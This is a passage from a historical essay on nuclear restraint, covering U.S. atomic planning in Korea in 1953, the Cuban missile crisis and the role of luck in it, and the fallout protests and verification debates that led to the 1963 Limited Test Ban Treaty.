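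Eisenhower worried mainly about foreign opinion, and the evidence that American opinion restrained him is much weaker. Civilian consultants told him that the public would support an all-out effort if the talks dragged on. The National Security Council's planners also expected majority support for vigorous action, though they thought the public would accept caution too. Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* cites November 1951 polling in which a majority of Americans supported using atomic weapons in Korea.

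Foreign opposition also came partly from fear of retaliation, not only from moral objections. Eisenhower explained that the allies feared becoming the battleground in an atomic war between the superpowers. In May he said that many Europeans thought a global war would be worse than surrendering to communism. Deterrence was therefore restraining the United States through its allies, much as the Soviet threat to Western Europe had before 1949.

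Walter Bedell Smith, the acting secretary of state, thought the alliance might temporarily fall apart if the United States widened the war, but that many allies would return if it won quickly. His expectation is hard to reconcile with a taboo in the strict sense, because allies who thought nuclear use was wrong in itself should have objected whether or not it worked.

The military objections explain why the United States did not use atomic weapons on the front line. In March 1953, the army chief of staff, General J. Lawton Collins, was "very skeptical" of using them there, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* for a meeting that month. The Chinese and North Koreans had dug in along 150 miles of front, and a recent test had shown that well-entrenched soldiers could survive close to an atomic explosion.

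These objections do not explain why the United States spared Manchuria. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, thought atomic bombs would be effective against bases there. He had tried the largest American conventional bomb on a dam on the Yalu River, which forms much of the Chinese border, but it left only a small scar. Atomic bombs were also less scarce by 1953, since the American stockpile had grown from about 300 in 1950 to more than 1,000.

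Deterrence better explains the reluctance to attack Manchuria. Collins warned that the ports of Pusan and Inchon were ideal targets for a Soviet atomic bomb, as was any fleet landing troops. The United Nations forces therefore had more to lose from an exchange of atomic attacks than their enemies did. Eisenhower also worried about retaliation against Japan, although the Soviets could have attacked Japanese cities with conventional bombs. The threat of serious damage in Asia gave both men reason for caution, whether or not they believed the Soviet Union could destroy the United States. Even so, Eisenhower thought a quick attack would reduce the risk of Soviet intervention, and he was willing to keep planning one.

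Some statements fit all three explanations. Paul Nitze, the State Department's policy planning director, said at the March meeting that there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using the bomb and that the question was whether the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. He then listed the bomb's doubtful effectiveness, the damage a failure would do to the value of the stockpile, trouble with allies and possible Soviet retaliation. Quoting only one of these items could make him appear to support any one of the explanations. That he weighed them all suggests that policymakers saw breaking the norm as a serious disadvantage but did not yet treat the norm as an absolute prohibition.

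### Did nuclear threats end the war?

The two sides signed an armistice on 27 July 1953. Eisenhower later gave much of the credit to nuclear threats. In May his government had hinted, through India and other channels, that it might widen the war and use atomic weapons if the talks failed.

The timing does not fit this claim well. Stalin died on 5 March, and China proposed resuming the talks on 30 March. The next day Dulles told the National Security Council that the United States might now get an armistice on terms Truman had sought but failed to get. By 13 May Smith considered an armistice very likely. The council did not adopt its atomic plan until a week later, and Dulles visited India just after that. The May warnings cannot explain China's offer, though they may have sped up the final agreement on prisoners in June.

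A broader version of the claim is harder to rule out. Chinese leaders knew that the United States had atomic bombs and a new president who had promised to end the war, and they may have expected him to escalate. But U.S. records can only show what American officials intended to threaten, and Stalin's death explains the change in March at least as well.

Plans to use nuclear weapons in Korea continued after the armistice. In November 1953 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for advance presidential authority to use them immediately if the fighting resumed. The State Department replied in *JCS Memorandum* that it could not assess the political effects until it knew more about the targets. According to Gleason (1953), who took the National Security Council's minutes, the British and French put up "very stubborn resistance" that December to using atomic weapons automatically.

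### Vietnam and the stronger norm

The United States faced a similar choice in Vietnam, with many more weapons and a stronger norm against using them. In *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, Tannenwald (2003) finds that it had plenty of warheads and suitable targets, including ports, bridges and airfields. In 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that the military could no longer justify restraint, as it had in Korea, by saying it lacked battlefield nuclear weapons. Eisenhower advised President Johnson in 1965 not to be bound by the "gentleman's agreement" against nuclear use in Korea. Johnson gave little serious consideration to using nuclear weapons, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with it. Officials did worry that nuclear use could bring China into the war,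 so Vietnam is not a pure test of the taboo either. But they rejected the bomb with much less argument than Eisenhower's advisers had needed in 1953, and the United States eventually accepted defeat without using it.

### What Korea leaves unexplained

The norm against using nuclear weapons explains why Eisenhower and Dulles found the bomb politically difficult to use, but not why they were still willing to plan a large atomic attack. Deterrence explains their hesitation to widen the war. It does not explain why opponents objected more to atomic weapons than to conventional bombing that might do similar damage. Doubts about the bomb's military usefulness explain restraint at the front in Korea, but not in Manchuria. No arms-control treaty limited what Truman or Eisenhower could do.

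The course of the war also meant that Truman and Eisenhower never faced the hardest decisions. MacArthur's army escaped destruction in the winter of 1950, so Truman never had to apply the "military disaster" exception. The armistice came about ten months before the date Eisenhower had suggested for the atomic offensive. If the talks had collapsed, he might still have rejected the plan, but what he said in the spring of 1953 gives little reason to be confident of that.

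## The Cuban missile crisis, 1962, and the part played by luck

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. President John F. Kennedy faced an opponent that could strike American cities, unlike China and North Korea a decade earlier. The crisis is therefore the strongest case for deterrence. It is also central to the argument that luck prevented nuclear war, because several of the most dangerous events of 27 October were outside both leaders' control.

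### The balance of forces

The United States had far more usable nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. A full American attack would have used about 3,500 of them, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012). The Soviet Union had about 42 missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and 160 long-range bombers that would first have had to get through American and Canadian air defences. The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov later said that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and his military advisers knew the United States was ahead by about 17 to 1.

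The missiles in Cuba narrowed this gap a little. They could reach Washington, New Orleans and Houston, although only six to eight were operational by 28 October. A one-megaton warhead exploding in or near one of those cities would have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

Kennedy doubted that the missiles changed much militarily. On 16 October, the day he first saw photographs of the launch sites, he said it made no difference whether a missile came from the Soviet Union or from 90 miles away. The secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, called the matter "a domestic, political problem". In September, under pressure from Congress and the press, Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting such missiles in Cuba. The engineer Martin Hellman recounts in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that Kennedy now regretted the warning and told his advisers, "Last month I should have said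 we don't care".

### How deterrence helped cause the crisis

Khrushchev sent the missiles partly to deter an American invasion. In 1961 the United States had backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and in 1962 American politicians and magazines were calling for a full invasion. Notes in the National Security Archive's *Session of 22-23 Oct 1962* (2022) record Khrushchev telling the Presidium, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, that he did not want war but had "wanted to intimidate and restrain the USA". He told Kennedy much the same a few days later, but the private remark is better evidence because he had less reason to make his motives sound defensive to his own colleagues.

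Khrushchev may also have wanted to improve the overall nuclear balance and to answer the American missiles in Turkey, which had become operational that spring. When Kennedy complained that the Soviet move was as dangerous as putting American missiles in Turkey would be, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reminded him that the United States had done that. Eisenhower had seen the parallel in 1959 and thought Soviet missiles in Cuba or Mexico might force the United States to attack, but he went ahead with the Turkish plan.

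A threat can deter only an opponent who knows about it. Because Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly, they had no deterrent value until they were ready, and Kennedy had a reason to attack before then. Each government had frightened the other by trying to make itself or an ally safer, which fits Jervis's argument about contented states.

### Blockade instead of air strikes

Kennedy and almost all of his advisers initially favoured air strikes on the missile sites, and many expected an invasion to follow. He persuaded newspapers to hold back the story for about a week, which gave him time to reconsider without public pressure to act. He eventually chose a naval blockade. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) explains that he called it a "quarantine" because other countries would regard a blockade as an act of war. His staff had also prepared a speech announcing that air strikes had taken place.

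In his speech on 22 October, Kennedy promised "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if anyone launched a missile from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere.

One discussion among Kennedy's advisers shows why air strikes looked dangerous. Dean Acheson, Truman's former secretary of state, recommended destroying the missiles. Asked what the Soviets would do next, he said they would probably destroy the American missiles in Turkey, and the United States would then have to hit a missile base inside the Soviet Union. When asked what would follow that, Acheson said he hoped "cooler heads will prevail".

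*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes a school of thought in which nuclear weapons discourage escalation at every level of a crisis. Kennedy's choice of a blockade fits this view well. He had a large nuclear advantage and could probably have destroyed the Soviet forces in Cuba with conventional weapons, but he held back. The blockade is also a good example of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". Kennedy did not have to threaten immediate nuclear war, because a collision between ships might start a fight that neither government could stop.

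### Fear on both sides

On 26 October Khrushchev (1962) wrote Kennedy a long letter, which the American embassy in Moscow forwarded as a *Department of State Telegram*. He wrote that he had taken part in two wars and knew that a war ended only after it had "rolled through cities and villages". He compared the crisis to a knotted rope and warned that if both men kept pulling, the knot would become too tight for either to untie. He offered to send no more weapons to Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade.

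Letters to an opponent are partly bargaining, but Soviet records suggest that Khrushchev meant what he wrote. The previous day he had told the Presidium that he would offer, when the time seemed right, to dismantle the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade, according to the summary of *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962) in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. But *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) shows that on 27 October he added a demand that the United States withdraw from its bases in Turkey.

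By then the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, was convinced that an American invasion was coming, and he urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike first. The notes of the Presidium's meeting on 28 October record no such proposal from anyone present. According to *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), Khrushchev told his colleagues that he had ordered retaliation if the Americans attacked, and that the Soviet Union would dismantle the missiles.

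Kennedy was frightened too. His brother Robert, the attorney general, recalled that the president's "time of greatest worry" came when McNamara told him about the use of depth charges against Soviet submarines (quoted by Unredacted). Kennedy later put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". His advisers were less alarmed, at least in retrospect. Bundy estimated the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, said they had seen no real risk of one. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) finds it sobering that a president would start a confrontation he considered so dangerous.

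### The secret trade

Kennedy ended the crisis partly through a secret concession. On the evening of 27 October he sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey but could not say so publicly. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he was withdrawing the missiles from Cuba. The only concession the United States made publicly was a promise not to invade the island.

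When Khrushchev tried to confirm the trade in writing, Robert Kennedy returned the letter and said that such a document could ruin his political career. The president misled Truman and Eisenhower about the deal. He also helped edit a magazine article that mocked Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, for wanting to trade bases. Kennedy's former aides kept the secret for more than 25 years, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter, removed the trade from Robert Kennedy's diary before it was published.

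For a generation, therefore, Americans learned that Kennedy had made Khrushchev back down with threats alone, when the settlement had also given Khrushchev a way out. Khrushchev may not have needed the Turkish concession, since on 25 October he had been willing to settle for a promise not to invade Cuba. But Kennedy could not have known that, and he was prepared to concede more than he admitted to avoid war.

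### Two spy planes on 27 October

On the day Kennedy made his secret offer, Captain Chuck Maultsby got lost while flying an American U-2 spy plane over the Arctic and strayed deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet commanders might have mistaken his flight for the last reconnaissance before an attack. Soviet fighters went up to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to bring him home.

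Because of the crisis, the Air Force had replaced the F-102s' conventional air-to-air missiles with nuclear ones, so a single pilot over Alaska could have fired a nuclear weapon in a dogfight. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted by Hellman, notes that the only remaining control was "the discipline of the individual pilots". Maultsby got out of Soviet airspace before the American and Soviet fighters met.

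About an hour after Maultsby entered Soviet airspace, a Soviet missile brought down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier that if a U-2 was shot down, the United States would attack the site that fired the missile. Kennedy changed his mind, which infuriated his military commanders. An attack would have killed Soviet soldiers and put Khrushchev under the same pressure to respond.

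### B-59 and the disputed role of Vasili Arkhipov

The Soviet Union had also sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. On 27 October American ships tracked one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal that it should surface. Its batteries were running out, and it came up that night among American destroyers and aircraft.

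The best reconstruction comes from the National Security Archive (2022), which published an account by Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard B-59. Arkhipov described searchlights, aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, and more than 300 shells fired past the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded by the lights and could not understand what was happening.

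Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in a 2012 interview that Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared. Savitsky could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, realised that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

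The evidence that Savitsky gave this order is second-hand. Ketov was not on the submarine, and the crew members who also reported the order did not witness the exchange on the conning tower. Savitsky died without giving a public account. In 1997, Arkhipov said only that a captain in that position *could* have dived instinctively and thought he was at war. He mentioned nuclear weapons only when referring to a newspaper headline, and he did not describe his own part. He was angry about the newspaper story, which he thought was part of a campaign to defame Soviet officers, so he had reason to say less than he knew. The submarine commanders' own report from December 1962 does not mention the incident. The Archive takes this as evidence that they were hiding it, but we would also expect them to leave it out if little had happened.

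The accounts also differ on the timing. According to Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit, Savitsky mistook the practice charges for real ones and ordered the torpedo armed before the submarine surfaced. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, places the dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced, when an American aircraft interrupted an exchange of searchlight signals.

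In popular accounts, Arkhipov formally vetoed an attack. Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?* (2015) describes how he overruled two senior officers who wanted to fire at an aircraft carrier. The Archive's reconstruction includes no such vote, only one officer calming another. Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, helped create the legend in 2002 when he told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported.

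Even in the cautious version of events, the submarine had a nuclear weapon, its captain had reason to think he was under attack, and the Americans harassing him did not know the risk.

### Weapons that could not deter

An invasion of Cuba might have been more dangerous than the encounter with B-59. By the time of the blockade, the Soviet Union had 158 nuclear warheads on or just off the island, nearly 100 of them for short-range weapons (Kristensen and Norris, 2012, *Cuban Missile Crisis*). American officials did not learn about the short-range weapons until 1992. McNamara then said that Soviet troops would "almost surely" have used them against an invasion, and that the United States would have had to respond with nuclear weapons.

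Historians disagree about whether Khrushchev ever authorised his commander in Cuba to fire these weapons without asking Moscow. In one account, the commander could do so if the Americans landed and he lost contact with Moscow, but Khrushchev cancelled this permission after Kennedy's speech. Frightened troops might have fired them even without permission. The weapons were meant to help protect Cuba, but they could not deter Kennedy's advisers, who were debating an invasion without knowing the weapons existed. Norris writes that American commanders had plans to invade on 28 October if Khrushchev had not given a positive answer by then.

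### The argument from luck

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) makes the best-known case that good management cannot fully explain the absence of nuclear accidents. He studied American nuclear forces to find out whether careful organisations could run very dangerous technology without serious accidents. He concluded that some accidents were inevitable, because the parts of a complicated system affect each other in ways nobody foresees. Precautions can even create new dangers. For example, the Air Force put nuclear missiles on the F-102 fighters to stop Soviet bombers, then sent them to rescue a lost spy plane.

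An outcome depends on luck if a small change that nobody planned could have reversed it. The blocked stairway on B-59 is an example, if Ketov's account is correct. McNamara later wrote in an article for the Arms Control Association that Kennedy's leadership had been essential, but that luck "also played a significant role".

In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas warns that believing nuclear crises are controllable is dangerous, because leaders may take greater risks in the next crisis. He also disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically produce the fear that deterrence depends on. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he accuses scholars of a "survivability bias", a failure to take seriously the catastrophes that might have happened.

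### The reply: caution and safeguards

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and rejected the claim that luck had saved the world. He found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had nearly always been careful, and that none of the incidents had come very close to nuclear war.

Events in Cuba give this reply some support. Kennedy refused to retaliate for Anderson's death. Khrushchev had originally planned to leave the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba and eventually give them to the Cubans. He took them home in December after deciding that Castro might not be a responsible owner, even though the Americans did not know about them and so could not have demanded their removal. For B-59 to cause a nuclear war, Savitsky would have had to repeat his order, the crew to obey it, the torpedo to work and Kennedy to respond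 with nuclear weapons. If each step had an even chance, the chance of all four would have been about 6%.

But the steps were not independent. The alert that exhausted Savitsky had also put American forces on edge, so one failure could have made the next more likely. There were also probably more close calls than researchers know about because, as Andrew Bennett points out, governments keep some of the evidence secret. The public did not hear about B-59 for more than thirty years.

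Caution and luck can also be hard to separate. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* finds that individuals have several times prevented disaster by disobeying their instructions. These cases are evidence of human judgment but poor evidence for the safeguards, and on another day someone else might have been on duty. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* attributes Kennedy's restraint to caution he learned from seeing combat in the Second World War and watching officials bungle the Bay of Pigs landing. It suggests that an AI system trained on the military doctrine of 1962 might have recommended the air strikes. Nobody can test this, but most of Kennedy's advisers did recommend them.

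Schelling thought deterrence needs some of this danger, because the blockade would have frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev less if nothing could have gone wrong. But risks they did not know about, such as the torpedo on B-59, made the crisis more dangerous without giving them any specific reason to be careful.

### What survival can prove

A long peace is weak evidence that deterrence was safe. If the chance of nuclear war is a constant p each year, the probability of no war in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this probability for the 42 years from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991.

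| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of none in 42 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 3% | 28% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 7% | 5% |

Surviving 42 years without a nuclear war is some evidence against the highest estimates of the risk. Someone who initially thought annual risks of 1% and 5% equally likely should now put about 85% on the lower figure. But the same record barely distinguishes an annual risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. Starting again from equal odds, the probability of the lower figure would rise only to about 59%. Any survivors would also see an unbroken record however high the risk had been, because a war that destroyed the world would leave nobody to count it.

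The risk varied over time. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk between 1955 and 2021. If Kennedy was right that the odds of war were at least one in three, and the war would have become nuclear, the crisis carried about as much risk as 42 years at 1% a year. It carried only one such year's risk if Bundy was right.

Hellman tries to learn more from the history by counting partial failures. He compares each year to a coin toss that has always come up tails, and argues that we can learn more from a toss where the coin wobbled on its edge, as in 1962, than from one where it fell flat. He puts the yearly risk at around 1%, with a range of about 0.33% to 3%. To him, 10% seems too high because the world has survived so long. He considers 0.1% too low because a thousand years would include roughly fifteen crises like the Cuban one,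 and he expects at least one of them to end in war.

That last step depends on how dangerous each crisis is. Fifteen crises would almost certainly produce a war at Kennedy's lower figure of one in three, but the chance would be only about 14% at Bundy's one in 100. Hellman also suggests a chance of around 25% that B-59 would have fired its nuclear torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. If Savitsky never gave the order, this figure has no basis. The calculation helps show which facts matter, but historians still disagree about them.

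### Deterrence, public pressure and treaties in October 1962

Deterrence explains why Kennedy avoided air strikes despite his 17 to 1 nuclear advantage. The risk of losing even a few cities seems to have mattered more to him than the relative size of the arsenals, as Waltz would expect. Khrushchev made the larger public concession, perhaps because of American nuclear superiority. But the United States was also much stronger in conventional forces around Cuba, so the outcome does not show which advantage swayed him. Deterrence is less good at explaining why Khrushchev gambled on putting missiles in Cuba, and it cannot explain what happened on B-59.

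The crisis barely tested the nuclear taboo, because Kennedy's advisers mainly argued about conventional attacks. Both leaders feared what a nuclear war would do to their own countries, which is enough to explain their caution without a moral norm. Public pressure in the United States mostly made compromise harder. Americans had demanded action over Cuba before the crisis began, and Kennedy hid the missile trade partly to protect his reputation. Popular alarm about nuclear war had less visible influence, though Khrushchev did thank Bertrand Russell, who was campaigning against the bomb, for his concern about the fate of the world.

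No arms-control treaty restrained either side in October 1962, although the crisis helped lead to a ban on most nuclear tests the following year. The two leaders relied on Kennedy's unwritten promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. There were no inspectors, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. Kennedy kept it, and according to the National Security Archive (2023), the Air Force dismantled the missiles in April 1963 without its commanders knowing that the removal was part of a deal.

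## Fallout, public protest and the test ban treaty of 1963

On 5 August 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Historians call it the Partial or Limited Test Ban Treaty because it allowed underground tests. It was the first treaty to restrict the superpowers' nuclear weapons, and it came after almost a decade of protest. It is the clearest example of public fear leading to a treaty, though much of that fear was of the tests rather than of nuclear war.

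### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the actual yield was 15 megatons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The wind shifted and carried fallout, the radioactive debris from the explosion, over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. *The Bravo Accident* lists 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen who were significantly exposed, and one of the fishermen died.

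In Japan, women started a petition against nuclear weapons that 32 million people eventually signed (Wittner, 2004, *The Power of Protest*). That was more than a third of the population.

Within weeks the alarm reached President Eisenhower, who saw it mainly as a problem for America's reputation. In May 1954 he told the National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and suggested that a pause in testing would put the Soviets on the spot. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, resisted the idea and played down the danger of fallout. Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule him. Tests worldwide rose from 16 in 1954 to 116 in 1958.

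### Strontium-90 in milk and teeth

Fallout worried people far from the test sites because of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that behaves chemically like calcium. Rain and snow bring it down to the soil, plants absorb it, cows eat the plants, and it ends up in milk. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public, explained that people got about half of their strontium-90 from milk. Growing children build strontium-90 into their bones and teeth, and it takes 28 years to lose half its radioactivity.

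The committee, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, began collecting baby teeth in December 1958. The crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it absorbed while forming, so a tooth that falls out at age six or seven still shows what the child and its mother consumed around the time of birth. Volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. By 1970 they had collected almost 300,000 teeth, according to the Becker Medical Library's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*.

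A laboratory at Washington University measured the strontium-90 in baby teeth in picocuries per gram of calcium. One picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute. Rosenthal's *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* reports an average of 0.45 for St. Louis and German children born between 1952 and 1954. In the front teeth of St. Louis children, the average was 2.19 for those born in 1956 and 3.46 for those born in 1958. It peaked at 10.6 in late 1963 and early 1964, when the level in milk was also highest. The Becker Medical Library describes a hundredfold rise between 1945 and 1965, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* gives a fiftyfold rise between 1950 and 1963. These ratios depend heavily on the starting year, because the early levels were close to zero.

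These measurements showed that people had been exposed to fallout, but not that it had made them ill. Rosenthal wrote years later that the biological effects of such levels were still unknown. In 2001 a study by American government health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The risk to any one person was small, but the Atomic Energy Commission had been wrong to deny that the tests harmed health.

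The Becker Medical Library also credits the survey with helping to persuade President Kennedy to negotiate the treaty, but the dates suggest a more modest role. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the laboratory opened only in 1961, three years after the superpowers first stopped testing. *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, which the survey's director, Louise Reiss, published that year, covered 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. Most of the children with the highest levels still had their baby teeth when Kennedy signed the treaty. But the physician Eric Reiss presented the survey's results to the Senate in support of the treaty.

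There is better evidence that contaminated milk worried Kennedy. Notes of a National Security Council meeting in April 1962 record that "everyone but the President" seemed to think radiation in milk was "no real problem", according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department history. But he approved a new series of atmospheric tests at the same meeting.

### Petitions, SANE and "On the Beach"

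The American chemist Linus Pauling organised scientists against testing, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition that more than 9,000 of them had signed. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, had begun its campaign two months earlier with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who helped found SANE, wrote the text, arguing that ending tests would stop the contamination and provide "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control", as Wittner recalls in *Looking Back*.

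Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) also linked fallout to nuclear war. In the novel, a war has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere, and people in Australia wait for the fallout to reach them. The film version appeared in 1959, too late to have helped bring about the first pause in testing, which began in 1958. According to Drollette (2026) in *Introduction*, Helen Caldicott, an Australian doctor who became a leading anti-nuclear campaigner, says such books and films inspired her. Her example suggests that part of the story's influence came much later.

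It is not clear that politicians lost votes by supporting tests. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, made stopping tests a major campaign issue and lost heavily to Eisenhower. Foreign opinion seems to have put more direct pressure on Eisenhower's government. In April 1958 Dulles warned that the country might lose allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain, and asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

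### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put Eisenhower under pressure to do the same. He complained that tests were "not evil" but "people have been brought to believe" they were. That August he agreed to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too, and on 31 October the three governments began negotiating a permanent ban. Eisenhower told Strauss that the Atomic Energy Commission's approach offered "no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

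Public fear gave Eisenhower a reason to stop testing, and the pause also looked militarily advantageous. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had advised in March that the United States would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year. A verified ban would help preserve that lead.

Without a treaty, the moratorium could last only as long as each government thought it worthwhile. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and carried out 58 atmospheric tests by the end of the year. Kennedy resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the nuclear powers set off a record 178 explosions, although protest against testing had been strong for years.

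### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Distant instruments can detect an atmospheric test by its radioactive debris, which wind carries across borders, and by its sound waves and electromagnetic pulse. A well-contained underground test traps most of its debris, so distant instruments have to rely on the tremor it causes.

The hard part is showing that the tremor was not an earthquake. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others as rock slips along a fault. Background noise can hide this difference when a small tremor is recorded from far away, and small earthquakes are common.

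Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study how to detect nuclear tests. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The agreement soon weakened, because American data from underground tests that autumn seemed to show that bombs were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the Americans kept the work so secret that they took several years to find the mistake.

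Albert Latter, a scientist at RAND, also warned that a government could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. In theory, this could make a 100-kiloton explosion look like one of half a kiloton. But hiding even a 10-kiloton test would have required a cavity of about a million cubic metres, or a sphere some 125 metres across.

In February 1960 the United States proposed a test ban that would leave out underground tests below about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that everyone also stopped those smaller tests while scientists worked on detection. Khrushchev would discuss the number of inspections only at the Paris summit that May. Two weeks before the summit, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

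### How many inspections?

An inspection would send a team to the site of a suspicious tremor to look for signs of a bomb. In 1959 American officials discussed asking for 100 inspections a year. The two sides came much closer over the next four years, as Burr and Montford and Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* record:

| Date | Western position (inspections a year) | Soviet position (inspections a year) |
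|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, from November |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above the 1960 threshold, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If five of the 100 were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited one, 20 inspections would give them about a 68% chance of catching at least one test. The chance would fall to 31% with seven inspections and 14% with three.

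These assumptions are crude. Intelligence could guide inspectors to the most suspicious sites, but they might also search the right area and find nothing. The overestimate of earthquakes also lowered the calculated chance of detection. With only 50 unidentified tremors a year, seven inspections would have a 55% chance of catching at least one of the five tests.

No calculation could show how much risk of cheating was acceptable. In 1959 Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles as Eisenhower's secretary of state, would accept an imperfect verification system if it gave enough reason not to cheat, while conservative Republican senators wanted an ironclad one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which applies the episode to agreements on AI, describes both the Soviet offer of three inspections a year and the American demand for seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate.

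Inspection also mattered to each side for reasons beyond telling nuclear tests from earthquakes. Eisenhower saw it as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev called it spying, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Stalin's government had faced the same problem with the Baruch Plan in 1946, because inspection would have revealed its atomic plants to a stronger rival.

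A misunderstanding made the dispute over inspections worse. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Afterward the Soviets believed the United States would accept two to four inspections a year, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more.

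### The smaller treaty

The Western governments had already offered to ban only the tests they could detect without sending inspectors. They proposed a ban limited to atmospheric tests in April 1959 and again in September 1961, and in August 1962 they drafted a treaty that also covered tests in space and under water. Khrushchev rejected each offer and demanded a complete ban.

Khrushchev changed his mind about a limited test ban on 2 July 1963. When the American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, met him in Moscow on 15 July, he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. Harriman reported that there was "obviously no use arguing", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The negotiators turned to the limited ban and finished in ten days. The ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty LTBT* (2016), a collection of interviews with American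 diplomats, attributes this speed to years of earlier discussion.

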